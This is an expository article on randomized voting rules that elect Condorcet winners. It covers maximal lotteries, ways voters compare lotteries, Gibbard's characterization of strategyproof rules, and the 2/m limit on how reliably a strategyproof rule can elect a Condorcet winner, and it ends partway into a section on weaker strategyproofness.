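# Strategic manipulation and efficiency of randomized voting rules that elect Condorcet winners

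## Voting by lottery: the rules and how voters compare their outcomes

A voting rule turns the rankings of a group of voters into a choice for the whole group. Most rules name a single winner. A randomized rule assigns each alternative a probability, and the winner is drawn from the resulting lottery. Social choice theory, the branch of economics and mathematics that studies voting rules, has dealt with randomized rules since the late 1960s, in part because they can avoid some conflicts that no deterministic rule can. Much of the work asks whether a voter can get a better outcome by reporting a false ranking (strategic manipulation), and whether a rule ever returns a lottery when another would suit every voter at least as well and some voter better (inefficiency). The answers depend a good deal on whether the rule must elect any alternative that beats every other in head-to-head majority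 votes, a requirement that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century.

### Majority cycles

A *profile* lists every voter's ranking of the alternatives. Rankings here are strict, so no voter is indifferent between two alternatives. The *majority margin* of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative with a positive majority margin over every other alternative.

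Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose one voter ranks a, b, c (best first), a second ranks b, c, a, and a third ranks c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority preference is therefore a cycle, and whichever alternative a rule elects, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative.

The argument for a lottery here is the same as the argument for tossing a coin. *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of randomized voting (Brandt, 2017), starts with two voters who disagree about two alternatives, where any deterministic choice favours one voter or one alternative for no reason. The three-voter cycle has the same symmetry, because replacing a with b, b with c and c with a throughout gives the same three rankings, held by different voters. A rule that ignores the names of voters and alternatives must therefore give each alternative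 probability 1/3.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies, published between 1955 and 2009, which found that majority cycles may occur but are probably not widespread. Cycles are more likely when there are more alternatives. In simulations with 15 voters and a spatial model of opinion that political scientists often use, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives and 59% of the time with 50. A rule that randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner would therefore rarely randomize in a political election, but would do so fairly often when voters choose among many alternatives.

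Brandl and colleagues grant that choosing the US president by lottery would be highly controversial. They think lotteries are better suited to small, recurring decisions, such as where coworkers have lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. The probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or a time slot, in which case no lottery is needed.

### Maximal lotteries

The best-known randomized rule in Condorcet's spirit extends his majority comparisons from alternatives to lotteries. The *expected majority margin* of a lottery p over a lottery q is the average majority margin of an alternative drawn from p over one drawn independently from q. A lottery is a *maximal lottery* if its expected majority margin over every other lottery is at least zero. A maximal lottery always exists, even when every alternative loses a majority vote to some other alternative.

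A two-player game shows that every profile has a maximal lottery. Each player names an alternative without knowing the other's choice, and the first player receives the majority margin of her alternative over his, or pays it if the margin is negative. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because swapping the players only flips the sign of the payment. Players may randomize, and a maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy, meaning a way of randomizing that never loses on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a game has an equilibrium, and by symmetry neither player can expect more than zero in equilibrium. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) describes the same game as one between an attacker and a defender.

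If a Condorcet winner x exists, a player who always names x has a positive expected payoff against any lottery that might select another alternative. No such lottery can be maximal, so the only maximal lottery selects x with probability 1. A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it selects the Condorcet winner with probability 1 whenever one exists.

With three alternatives in a cycle, a short calculation gives the maximal lottery. Let a beat b by a margin of u, b beat c by v, and c beat a by w, all three positive, and write p(a), p(b) and p(c) for the probabilities. The margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against the alternatives in it, so it suffices to check three opponents:

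- against a: w·p(c) − u·p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: u·p(a) − v·p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: v·p(b) − w·p(a) ≥ 0

The second line gives u·p(a) ≥ v·p(c), the first gives v·p(c) ≥ (uv/w)·p(b), and the third gives (uv/w)·p(b) ≥ u·p(a). This chain starts and ends with u·p(a), so all three inequalities are equalities. The probabilities of a, b and c are therefore in the ratio v : w : u, which means each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

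Brandl, Brandt and Stricker illustrate the rule with five voters in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*. Two voters rank the alternatives a, b, c; two rank them b, c, a; and one ranks them c, a, b. The voters prefer a to b by 3 to 2, b to c by 4 to 1, and c to a by 3 to 2. The table shows the margin of each row alternative over each column alternative, which is also the row player's payoff.

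| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| **c** | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Here u = 1, v = 3 and w = 1, and the maximal lottery selects a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. The large share of a is a little surprising, since a beats b by only one vote and loses to c by one vote. It results from b's three-vote margin over c. An opponent who names b gains 3 when the lottery selects c and loses 1 when it selects a, so a must be three times as likely as c for the opponent's expected gain to be zero.

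### History, uniqueness and computation

Germain Kreweras described a version of the rule in 1965, and Peter Fishburn independently proposed the rule and studied it in much more depth. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, presented it as a way to build, from paired-comparison votes, a lottery that is socially as preferred as every other. Kreweras's version uses only the winner of each majority vote, which amounts to replacing every positive margin by 1 and every negative one by −1. On the five-voter profile it gives each alternative 1/3. Fishburn's definition covers this version, the version that uses the margins themselves, and many others in between. Brandl and colleagues point out that for some profiles Kreweras's version and the margin-based version give positive probability to entirely different alternatives. From here on, "maximal lottery"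 means the margin-based version.

Economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the rule or a variant of it, apparently several times, and some methods of training language models on human comparisons are also meant to produce a maximal lottery. Part of the rule's appeal is that it is the only one that satisfies both *population-consistency* and *composition-consistency*, given some mild background conditions and an unlimited supply of possible alternatives, as Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*. Population-consistency requires that if two separate electorates both choose a lottery, it is still one of the chosen lotteries when they merge. Composition-consistency concerns near-duplicates of an alternative, which every voter ranks next to each other. Adding them must not change the probabilities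 of the other alternatives, and the duplicates must share their joint probability as they would in a vote among themselves.

Adding an entirely new alternative can change the probabilities of existing ones. If two of three voters prefer a to b and there are no other alternatives, the maximal lottery gives b probability 0. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) shows that adding a third alternative that completes a cycle can raise b's probability to 1/3, even though no voter has changed their mind about a and b.

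A profile can have more than one maximal lottery if the number of voters is even. For example, if half of them prefer a to b and half prefer b to a, the margin is zero and every lottery over the two is maximal. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton showed in 1997 that there is exactly one when the number of voters is odd and their rankings are strict. The proof uses the fact that every margin between two different alternatives is then odd. If p and q are both maximal, the expected margin of each over the other is zero, and one can show from this that both have zero expected margin against every alternative that p or q uses. This condition gives a system of linear equations that both lotteries solve. If the number of such alternatives is even, their margin matrix has an odd and therefore nonzero determinant, so the only solution is all zeros, which is not a lottery. If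 the number is odd, the solutions form a line through the origin, and only one point on it has probabilities that add up to 1. So p and q are the same, and the number of alternatives with positive probability is odd.

A computer can find a maximal lottery by linear programming in time that grows polynomially with the number of alternatives. The unknowns are the probabilities, which must be non-negative, add up to 1, and give an expected margin of at least zero against each alternative. These constraints are linear, and any solution is a maximal lottery. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes the polynomial running time for the case in which the alternatives are AI agents under evaluation.

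Maximal lotteries can also be approximated without a computer. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a procedure that uses an urn of balls, each labelled with an alternative. In each round, a random voter draws two balls and picks the alternative she prefers. That alternative wins the round, and she relabels the losing ball with it before returning both to the urn. Occasionally, someone relabels a random ball with a random alternative, so that no alternative disappears permanently. With enough balls and rare enough random relabelling, the long-run frequencies of the winners come close to a maximal lottery, though this may take a great many balls and rounds. Voters only have to compare two alternatives at a time. A voter who cares only about the current round does best to answer honestly, but one who also cares about later rounds may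 be able to influence the urn's contents in her favour.

### Three other rules

*Random dictatorship* picks one voter, each with equal probability, and elects that voter's favourite alternative. An alternative's probability of winning is therefore the share of voters who rank it first.

The *Condorcet rule* returns the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise it gives all alternatives the same probability.

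The *randomized Copeland rule* draws two alternatives at random and elects the one that a majority prefers, tossing a coin if they tie. Each alternative's probability of winning is therefore proportional to its Copeland score, which is the number of alternatives it beats by majority plus half the number it ties.

The next table applies all four rules to two profiles of five voters. The first is the cycle above. The second comes from *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022). In it, three voters rank a, b, c; one ranks b, a, c; and one ranks c, a, b. A majority ranks a first, so a is the Condorcet winner.

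| Rule | Cycle (a, b, c) | Condorcet winner a (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Condorcet rule | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 2/5, 2/5, 1/5 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| Randomized Copeland rule | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |

Maximal lotteries and the Condorcet rule are Condorcet-consistent, and the other two rules are not.

### How a voter compares two lotteries

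A voter who lies exchanges one lottery for another, so whether the lie pays depends on how she compares lotteries. Her ballot gives only a ranking of the alternatives, which leaves open how much better one is than the next. Social choice theorists have several ways of stretching a ranking of alternatives into a comparison of lotteries. Three of them matter for what follows, and an example from Brandt and colleagues serves for all three. A voter ranks a, b, c, d, and faces these lotteries:

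- b for sure
- a or d, with probability 1/2 each
- b or c, with probability 1/2 each

The most cautious comparison is *stochastic dominance*, or SD. A voter SD-prefers p to q if, for every alternative x, p is at least as likely as q to return an alternative she likes at least as much as x. Equivalently, p gives her at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that fits her ranking. She SD-prefers "b for sure" to "b or c", because the only difference is that probability moves from c up to b. But SD cannot rank "b for sure" against "a or d". If a has utility 1 and d has utility 0, she is better off with b when its utility is 0.9 and with the gamble when it is 0.1, and her ranking fits both values. SD also cannot rank "a or d" against "b or c", because the better choice depends on whether the utilities of b and c add up to more than 1.

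*Pairwise comparison*, or PC, can compare any two lotteries. A voter PC-prefers p to q if a draw from p is more likely to beat an independent draw from q, by her ranking, than to lose to it. "b for sure" beats "b or c" half the time and never loses, so she PC-prefers it, in line with SD. "b for sure" ties with "a or d" because it wins half the time and loses half the time. "a or d" also ties with "b or c", since a beats both b and c while d loses to both.

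These three verdicts already sit oddly together: she is indifferent between the first lottery and the second, and between the second and the third, but strictly prefers the first to the third. A small change in the numbers produces an outright cycle. Let the same voter compare

- b for sure,
- a with probability 3/5 and d with 2/5,
- a with probability 2/5 and c with 3/5.

The second lottery beats "b for sure" with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4. The third beats the second with probability 0.4, when the second returns d, and loses with probability 0.36, when the second returns a and the third returns c. "b for sure" beats the third with probability 0.6 and loses with probability 0.4. No assignment of utilities can reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle and ranking lotteries by expected utility cannot produce one.

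One can defend PC as a way to avoid regret, because the voter chooses the lottery that is less likely to leave her wishing she had chosen the other. But PC ignores how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. She must prefer a lottery that gives a with probability 51% and d with probability 49% to getting b for sure, even if b is almost as good as a and d is a disaster. PC is closely connected to maximal lotteries. A lottery is maximal if and only if, when one outcome is drawn from it and one from any other lottery, a randomly chosen voter is at least as likely to prefer its outcome as the other's.

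Fishburn proved that when SD ranks two lotteries, PC ranks them the same way. Given a lottery q, each alternative can be scored by its chance of beating a draw from q minus its chance of losing to one. A higher-ranked alternative never scores lower, so the scores can serve as utilities consistent with the voter's ranking. The average score under q is zero, so if a voter SD-prefers p to q, the average score under p is at least zero, as PC requires.

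*PC1* is the PC comparison restricted to pairs in which at least one lottery is a sure outcome; it leaves all other pairs unranked. To compare "b for sure" with a lottery, the voter only needs to check whether the lottery gives more total probability to alternatives above b or below b. PC1 thus ranks "b for sure" above "b or c" and ties it with "a or d", but does not rank the two gambles against each other. It requires much less arithmetic than PC, and strict PC1 preferences never cycle.

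### Strong and weak strategyproofness

With everyone else's ballots fixed, each ranking a voter could report gives her a lottery. A rule is *strategyproof* in the strong sense if, for every profile and every voter, the lottery she gets by reporting her true ranking is at least as good for her as any lottery she could get by lying. It is *weakly strategyproof* if lying never gets a voter a lottery she strictly prefers to the honest one. The two definitions differ only when a lie leads to a lottery that the voter cannot compare with the honest one, which violates the strong definition but not the weak one.

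Strong and weak strategyproofness differ widely under SD. A rule violates SD-strategyproofness if some lie raises the voter's expected utility under at least one utility function that fits their true ranking. It violates weak SD-strategyproofness only if some lie raises expected utility under every such function. The two notions are equivalent under PC, which ranks every pair of lotteries. Under PC1, only the weak notion is of interest. Even a rule that ignores the ballots and always returns the uniform lottery would violate the strong one, because PC1 cannot compare the uniform lottery with itself.

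SD-strategyproofness implies PC-strategyproofness, since PC agrees with SD wherever SD ranks a pair. PC-strategyproofness implies both weak SD-strategyproofness and weak PC1-strategyproofness, because a strict gain under SD or PC1 is also a strict gain under PC. The two weak properties rule out different manipulations. Moving from b for certain to a lottery with a at 3/5 and d at 2/5 is a gain under PC1, but SD does not rank the two. Moving from an even lottery between b and c to an even lottery between a and b is a gain under SD, but PC1 does not rank them.

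Terminology varies between papers. Brandl and colleagues, in their comparison of maximal lottery schemes, use "SD-strategyproofness" for the weak form. Here "strategyproof" without a prefix always means SD-strategyproof in the strong sense. This is the usual meaning in work that follows Allan Gibbard's papers of the 1970s, and *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) uses it too.

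Some rules meet this condition, strong as it is. Under random dictatorship, a false ranking matters only if the voter who submitted it is drawn, and then it can only replace her favourite with something she likes less. Under the randomized Copeland rule, a false ranking can change the result only within a pair of alternatives, and only in favour of the one she likes less. Under both rules, a false ranking therefore either moves probability down her true ranking or leaves it unchanged. However, these are the two rules in the table that gave the Condorcet winner a probability below 1.

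## Why no Condorcet-consistent lottery is strategyproof

No Condorcet-consistent rule is strategyproof when there are at least three voters and three alternatives. This follows from a general theorem of Gibbard's, but two profiles are enough to prove it for three voters and three alternatives, as Brandt and colleagues show in their paper on relaxed Condorcet-consistency.

### A proof with two profiles

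In the cycle where voter 1 reports a, b, c; voter 2 reports b, c, a; and voter 3 reports c, a, b, there is no Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule may return any lottery. Whichever lottery it returns, at least one alternative has positive probability. Suppose that a does.

Now suppose that voter 1's true ranking is a, c, b. The other two rankings stay the same.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
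|---|---|---|---|
| **True rankings** | a, c, b | b, c, a | c, a, b |
| **After voter 1 lies** | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b |

In the true rankings, voters 1 and 3 prefer c to b, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. So c is the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect it with probability 1, which gives voter 1's favourite, a, probability 0. If voter 1 swaps b and c on her ballot, the profile becomes the cycle and a has positive probability. The honest lottery is therefore not SD-at-least-as-good as the one she gets by lying, so the rule is not strategyproof.

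The argument also works if a has probability 0 in the cycle. If b has a positive probability, let voter 2's true ranking be b, a, c. Then a is the Condorcet winner, and voter 2 gains a chance of b by reporting b, c, a. If only c has a positive probability, voter 3 can manipulate in the same way when their true ranking is c, b, a.

The proof also works with more than three alternatives, if everyone ranks the added ones below a, b and c. If any of a, b and c has positive probability in the cycle, the same lie still works. If all the probability goes to the added alternatives, voter 1 can report a, c, b at the top of her ballot, which makes c the certain winner, and she prefers c to every added alternative. Adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings leaves every majority margin unchanged, so the proof covers every odd number of voters from three up, but even numbers require Gibbard's theorem.

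### Which voters gain from the lie

Voter 1 gives up the certainty of c, her second choice, for a chance of a and a risk of b. Whether she should do this depends on how much she likes c. Let a have utility 1, b utility 0 and c utility t, and write p(a), p(b) and p(c) for the probabilities in the cycle. Honesty gives her t, and lying gives her p(a) + t·p(c) on average. Lying is better when

t < p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)).

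The Condorcet rule and maximal lotteries both give each alternative probability 1/3 in this cycle, so the lie benefits the voter if t is below 1/2, meaning that she likes her favourite much more than the compromise. SD alone does not rank the two lotteries, because the lie also gives her a chance of her worst outcome. Some weaker definitions of strategyproofness therefore permit this manipulation.

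Voters 2 and 3 have lies similar to voter 1's, with thresholds of p(b) / (p(b) + p(c)) and p(c) / (p(c) + p(a)). Making a less likely than b in the cycle therefore discourages only voter 1. All three thresholds can be below 1/2 only if p(a) < p(b), p(b) < p(c) and p(c) < p(a), which is impossible. So under any Condorcet-consistent rule, at least one of the three lies benefits the voter who tells it for every t below 1/2.

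At t = 1/2, the voter's utilities are equally spaced. For none of the three lies to benefit the voter, no probability may exceed the next one around the cycle, so all three must be equal. The Condorcet rule returns equal probabilities here. Lederer (2021), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, shows that with three alternatives, requiring honesty to be optimal for voters with equally spaced utilities characterizes the Condorcet rule. But with four or more alternatives, Condorcet-consistency conflicts with strategyproofness even if the voters' utility functions come from a restricted set, as long as the set meets some minimal symmetry conditions.

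Restricting utilities helps more if one gives up Condorcet-consistency. Lederer (2025), in a later version with the same title, considers voters who value their favourite much more than anything else. For such voters, there are strategyproof rules that elect any alternative that all but k voters rank first. Voters of this kind also gain from lying in the two-profile proof, so whether a rule can be strategyproof for them depends heavily on which alternatives it must elect with certainty.

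### What strategyproof rules look like

The two-profile proof establishes a conflict but shows little about how severe it is. Judging the severity requires knowing which rules are strategyproof, and *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes all of them.

Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite had earlier proved, independently, that a strategyproof rule that does not randomize either always elects the same voter's favourite among the possible outcomes or has at most two possible outcomes. Randomized rules can combine these two possibilities. Gibbard calls a rule *unilateral* if it ignores every ballot except one particular voter's, and *duple* if it only ever elects one of two particular alternatives. He proved that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is a mixture of strategyproof rules that are each unilateral or duple. A mixture picks one of its component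 rules at random, with probabilities that do not depend on the ballots, and applies it.

Random dictatorship is a mixture of unilateral rules, and the randomized Copeland rule is a mixture of duple rules. Another unilateral rule might toss a coin between one voter's two favourite alternatives, and another duple rule might elect x over y only if two thirds of the voters prefer x. But none of these rules can use all the ballots and all the alternatives together to choose a good compromise. Gibbard considered mixtures of this kind "grossly defective" as a way of making community decisions. His examples of "unattractive" strategyproof rules were random dictatorship, the randomized Copeland rule, and a coin toss between the two.

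Gibbard's proof splits a strategyproof rule into its components. For each voter, he considers every swap of two neighbouring alternatives on her ballot and finds the smallest effect the swap can have on the probabilities, across all possible ballots of the other voters. These minimum effects define a unilateral component for that voter. After he subtracts all the unilateral components, the effect of swapping x and y depends only on which voters prefer x to y. The remainder therefore splits into separate votes on pairs of alternatives, which are the duple components.

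The theorem assumes that voters submit strict rankings. If voters may report ties, some strategyproof rules are not mixtures of this kind. For example, a rule can elect a dictator's favourite and, when the dictator ranks several alternatives joint first, let a second voter choose among them. Allowing ties helps little, however, because any strategyproof rule must still behave like one of Gibbard's mixtures on profiles without ties.

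### Two conditions on swaps

Gibbard also found a test that is easier to apply to a given rule. Suppose a voter ranks x immediately above y and then swaps them without changing the rest of her ballot.

- The rule is *nonperverse* if the swap never lowers the probability of y.
- The rule is *localized* if the swap never changes the probability of any third alternative.

A rule is strategyproof if and only if it meets both conditions.

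The conditions are sufficient because a voter's true ranking can be turned into any false one by swapping neighbours, and no swap in the sequence can raise her expected utility, whatever her utilities are. The alternative at the top of the false ranking moves up to first place, one position at a time, then the next one moves up to second place, and so on. Each swap raises an alternative past one that the voter truly prefers. Under the two conditions, each swap can only shift probability from the better of the two to the worse.

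The conditions are also necessary. If a localized rule is perverse, raising y above x lowers the probability of y and raises that of x by the same amount, so a voter who truly ranks x just above y gains from swapping them. If a rule is not localized, there is some group X of alternatives that comes first in both the true and the false ranking, and whose total probability changes when the voter switches between the two. Either ranking could be the true one, so suppose that lying raises the total from q to q + ε. Gibbard then constructs a utility function that makes the lie pay. It gives each alternative in X a utility of at least 1 but less than 1 + ε, and each of the others a utility of at least 0 but less than ε. The honest lottery is worth less than

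q(1 + ε) + (1 − q)ε = q + ε,

and the lottery from the lie is worth at least q + ε. A voter with these utilities cares almost exclusively about whether the winner belongs to X.

In the two-profile proof, voter 1 swaps b and c, and this changes the probability of a. The rule is therefore not localized, because it violates the definition when X = {a}. The next table gives the probabilities of a, b and c before and after her lie under the four rules introduced earlier.

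| Rule | Voter 1 reports a, c, b (true) | Voter 1 reports a, b, c (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet rule | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Maximal lottery | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Randomized Copeland rule | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Under the randomized Copeland rule, the lie moves a probability of 1/3 from voter 1's second choice to her last choice and does not help her favourite, a. Under random dictatorship, it changes no probabilities. Under both rules, a's probability is already 1/3 when c is the Condorcet winner, so the swap leaves it unchanged.

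### The random dictatorship theorem

A rule is *non-imposing* if every alternative wins with probability 1 in at least one profile. This is a very weak requirement, since any rule that always elects an alternative ranked first by every voter meets it. But with three or more alternatives, the only strategyproof and non-imposing rules are random dictatorships. The voters' chances of being dictator may differ but cannot depend on the ballots. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, it has to be uniform random dictatorship, which gives every voter the same chance.

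The theorem appears in this form in Brandt, Lederer and Tausch (2023), *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*. Gibbard's version, which he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, assumes ex post efficiency instead of non-imposition. An ex post efficient rule gives no probability to an alternative that all voters rank below the same other alternative, so it elects any unanimous favourite and is therefore non-imposing.

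The proof uses Gibbard's characterization. Suppose a strategyproof, non-imposing rule has a duple component that chooses between x and y. Because the rule is non-imposing, a third alternative z must win with probability 1 in some profile. The component elects x or y in that profile, so its weight must be 0. Only unilateral components remain. Each depends on one voter, who must have, for every alternative, a ballot that makes the component elect it with certainty. If the component did not elect her favourite when she voted honestly, she could gain by submitting the ballot that makes it do so. Since the component is strategyproof, it must always elect her favourite, which makes her its dictator.

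The conflict with Condorcet-consistency now holds for any number of voters from three up. Strategyproofness also conflicts with a much weaker requirement, that a rule elect with certainty any alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. A rule that meets this requirement is non-imposing, so if it is strategyproof, it must be a random dictatorship. If a voter with a positive chance of being dictator ranks y first and everyone else ranks x first, then with three or more voters a majority ranks x first, but y wins with positive probability, which violates the requirement.

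Condorcet-consistency is stronger than requiring a rule to elect an alternative whenever a majority ranks it first, because such an alternative is always a Condorcet winner. The weaker requirement, which does not cover compromise alternatives that few voters rank first, still conflicts with strategyproofness. This is because the proof only uses profiles in which all voters but one agree on the best alternative.

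Ranking ballots do not show how strongly voters feel, but richer ballots are not a general remedy for manipulation. Benoît (2002), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting Games When Lotteries and Ties Are Permitted*, proved a theorem in the style of Gibbard and Satterthwaite for rules that use full information about how voters rank lotteries. The theorem also applies to rules that permit ties, and it allows some restrictions on the rankings that voters may have.

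When the number of voters is odd, electing the Condorcet winner is strategyproof on the profiles that have one. Suppose one voter's lie changes the Condorcet winner from x to y. A majority preferred x to y before the lie and y to x after it, so the liar must have truly preferred x and reported the opposite. She therefore ends up with an outcome she likes less. In their paper on Condorcet domains, Brandt and colleagues show that every strategyproof and non-imposing rule for these profiles is a mixture of dictatorships and the rule that elects the Condorcet winner. They also show that if further profiles are added and the larger domain is sufficiently connected by swaps of neighbouring alternatives, only random dictatorships are strategyproof and non-imposing.

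A voter who manipulates the Condorcet rule must therefore either create or break a majority cycle, at least when the number of voters is odd. Manipulation is thus less worrying where cycles are rare, although changing one ballot can create a cycle even in a profile that has a Condorcet winner, as in the two-profile proof.

### How much a strategyproof rule can guarantee

A strategyproof rule cannot give every Condorcet winner probability 1, or even a large probability such as 90%. In their paper on relaxed Condorcet-consistency, Brandt and colleagues prove that with m alternatives and at least three voters, no strategyproof rule guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m.

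The randomized Copeland rule attains this ceiling. It draws one of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of alternatives uniformly at random and elects the majority winner of that pair. The Condorcet winner belongs to m − 1 pairs and wins each of them, so the rule elects it with probability 2/m.

To prove that no rule does better, Brandt and colleagues first show that they only need to consider symmetric rules, which treat all voters alike and all alternatives alike. They start with any strategyproof rule that guarantees the Condorcet winner a probability of at least α. They randomly shuffle the names of the voters and of the alternatives, apply the rule, and translate the result back. The resulting rule is symmetric, and it is also strategyproof because it is a mixture of strategyproof rules, one for each way of shuffling. Shuffling does not affect whether an alternative is the Condorcet winner, so the new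 rule still guarantees α. Any upper limit on α for symmetric strategyproof rules therefore applies to every strategyproof rule.

Barberà (1979) showed in *Majority and Positional Voting in a Probabilistic Framework* that every symmetric strategyproof rule is a mixture of a point-voting rule and a supporting-size rule. One can think of these as symmetric versions of Gibbard's unilateral and duple components. Let n be the number of voters.

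A *point-voting rule* gives an alternative a₁ points for each voter who ranks it first, a₂ points for each voter who ranks it second, and so on. The alternative's total is its probability of winning. Points are never negative, a higher position never earns fewer points than a lower one, and each of the n voters hands out 1/n points in total. Random dictatorship is the point-voting rule in which first place earns 1/n and all other places earn nothing.

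A *supporting-size rule* compares the alternatives in pairs. If i voters prefer x to y, x receives probability bᵢ from this comparison and y receives bₙ₋ᵢ. Each bᵢ is non-negative and never decreases as i grows, and bᵢ + bₙ₋ᵢ = 2/(m(m − 1)), the chance of drawing that pair at random. The randomized Copeland rule gives the whole amount to the majority winner and splits it equally if there is a tie.

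Under a supporting-size rule, each alternative takes part in m − 1 comparisons and receives a probability of at most 2/(m(m − 1)) from each. Its total probability therefore never exceeds 2/m, even if it is the Condorcet winner.

Point-voting rules need a different argument, because they can give an alternative probability 1. Under these rules, an alternative's probability depends only on its own positions, so rearranging the other alternatives doesn't change it. If some rearrangement would make x the Condorcet winner, then x must already have a probability of at least α. Brandt and colleagues construct profiles in which this holds for at least half of the alternatives at once. Their probabilities can sum to at most 1, which limits α.

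The construction uses three voters and five alternatives. Voters 1 and 2 rank the alternatives a, b, c, d, e, and voter 3 ranks them c, d, b, e, a. Two of the three voters rank a first, so a is the Condorcet winner. The next table shows how to make b or c the Condorcet winner instead, without changing that alternative's position on any ballot.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original profile: a wins** | a, b, c, d, e | a, b, c, d, e | c, d, b, e, a |
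| **b stays in place and wins** | a, b, c, d, e | d, b, a, c, e | c, e, b, a, d |
| **c stays in place and wins** | a, b, c, d, e | d, e, c, a, b | c, d, b, e, a |

In the middle row, each of the other four alternatives is above b on exactly one ballot, so b wins every comparison by 2 to 1. The same is true of c in the bottom row. A point-voting rule that guarantees α must therefore give a, b and c at least α each in the original profile, so α is at most 1/3, which is below the ceiling of 2/5.

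With three voters and any odd number m of alternatives, the same method gives (m + 1)/2 alternatives that could each become the Condorcet winner. The i-th of them is in position i on two ballots and in position m + 2 − 2i on the third. The three ballots together have exactly m − 1 places above it, one for each other alternative. So α is at most 2/(m + 1), which is less than 2/m.

If m is even, the construction uses every alternative except one, z, which goes at the bottom of two ballots and the top of the third. This gives m/2 potential Condorcet winners, so α is at most 2/m. It cannot equal 2/m, because the potential winners would then receive all the probability, and a point-voting rule must give z some because one voter ranks it first. A similar construction works for four voters, and adding pairs of voters with opposite rankings extends both constructions to larger electorates.

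The last step of the proof is to bound a mixture of a point-voting rule and a supporting-size rule. In some profile, the point-voting rule gives the Condorcet winner a probability below 2/m, and the supporting-size rule never gives any alternative more than 2/m, so the mixture cannot guarantee the Condorcet winner more than 2/m. It guarantees exactly 2/m only if the point-voting rule has no weight and the supporting-size rule gives each pair's full probability to the alternative the majority prefers, however narrow the majority. This is the randomized Copeland rule, so it is the only symmetric strategyproof rule that guarantees the Condorcet winner 2/m.

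Rules that treat the alternatives unequally can also elect the Condorcet winner with probability 2/m. For example, one can arrange the alternatives in a circle, draw one at random, and hold a majority vote between it and its neighbour on the right. The Condorcet winner takes part in two of the m possible votes and wins both.

The ceiling does not apply with two voters. A strict majority then requires both voters, so a Condorcet winner is an alternative that both rank first. Random dictatorship always elects such an alternative, so it is Condorcet-consistent as well as strategyproof. The two-profile proof cannot be adapted to this case because two voters cannot produce a cycle of strict majorities.

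### What the ceiling means in practice

The next table shows the lowest probability with which each of four strategyproof rules elects a Condorcet winner when there are 101 voters. The *randomized Borda rule* gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks it above another alternative, and draws the winner with probability proportional to these points. It belongs to both of Barberà's classes. The uniform lottery gives every alternative the same probability, regardless of the ballots.

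| Rule | 3 alternatives | 10 alternatives | 1,000 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Copeland rule | 66.7% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Randomized Borda rule | 33.7% | 10.1% | 0.101% |
| Uniform lottery | 33.3% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Random dictatorship | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

With three alternatives, the ceiling of 2/3 is perhaps tolerable. With ten, even the best rule can guarantee the Condorcet winner only a 1/5 chance of being elected, and with 1,000 the guarantee falls to 1/500. The best possible guarantee is always exactly twice the Condorcet winner's chance under a uniformly random choice.

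Random dictatorship does so badly because a Condorcet winner can be almost nobody's favourite. Suppose 50 voters rank a, c, b, another 50 rank b, c, a, and one ranks c first. Then c beats both a and b by 51 votes to 50, but random dictatorship elects c with probability 1/101. With four or more alternatives, a Condorcet winner may be no voter's first choice.

These figures are guarantees, and a rule may do better on particular profiles. If all 101 voters rank x first, random dictatorship elects x with certainty. The randomized Copeland rule still elects x with probability only 2/m, because x must be one of the two alternatives drawn. With ten alternatives, the rule would choose an alternative that every voter ranks below x 80% of the time.

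## Weaker definitions of strategyproofness and what they rescue

Under the Condorcet rule, voter 1's lie in the two-profile proof benefits her only if she likes her second choice less than half as much as her favourite. A weaker definition of strategyproofness could allow lies whose benefit depends on utilities that the ballot does not show, and some Condorcet-consistent rules might satisfy that definition.

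### What weak SD-strategyproofness rescues

The Condorcet rule, which returns the uniform lottery when there is no Condorcet winner, is weakly SD-strategyproof for any number of voters and alternatives. The proof has three cases, one for each way a voter's lie can change the outcome.

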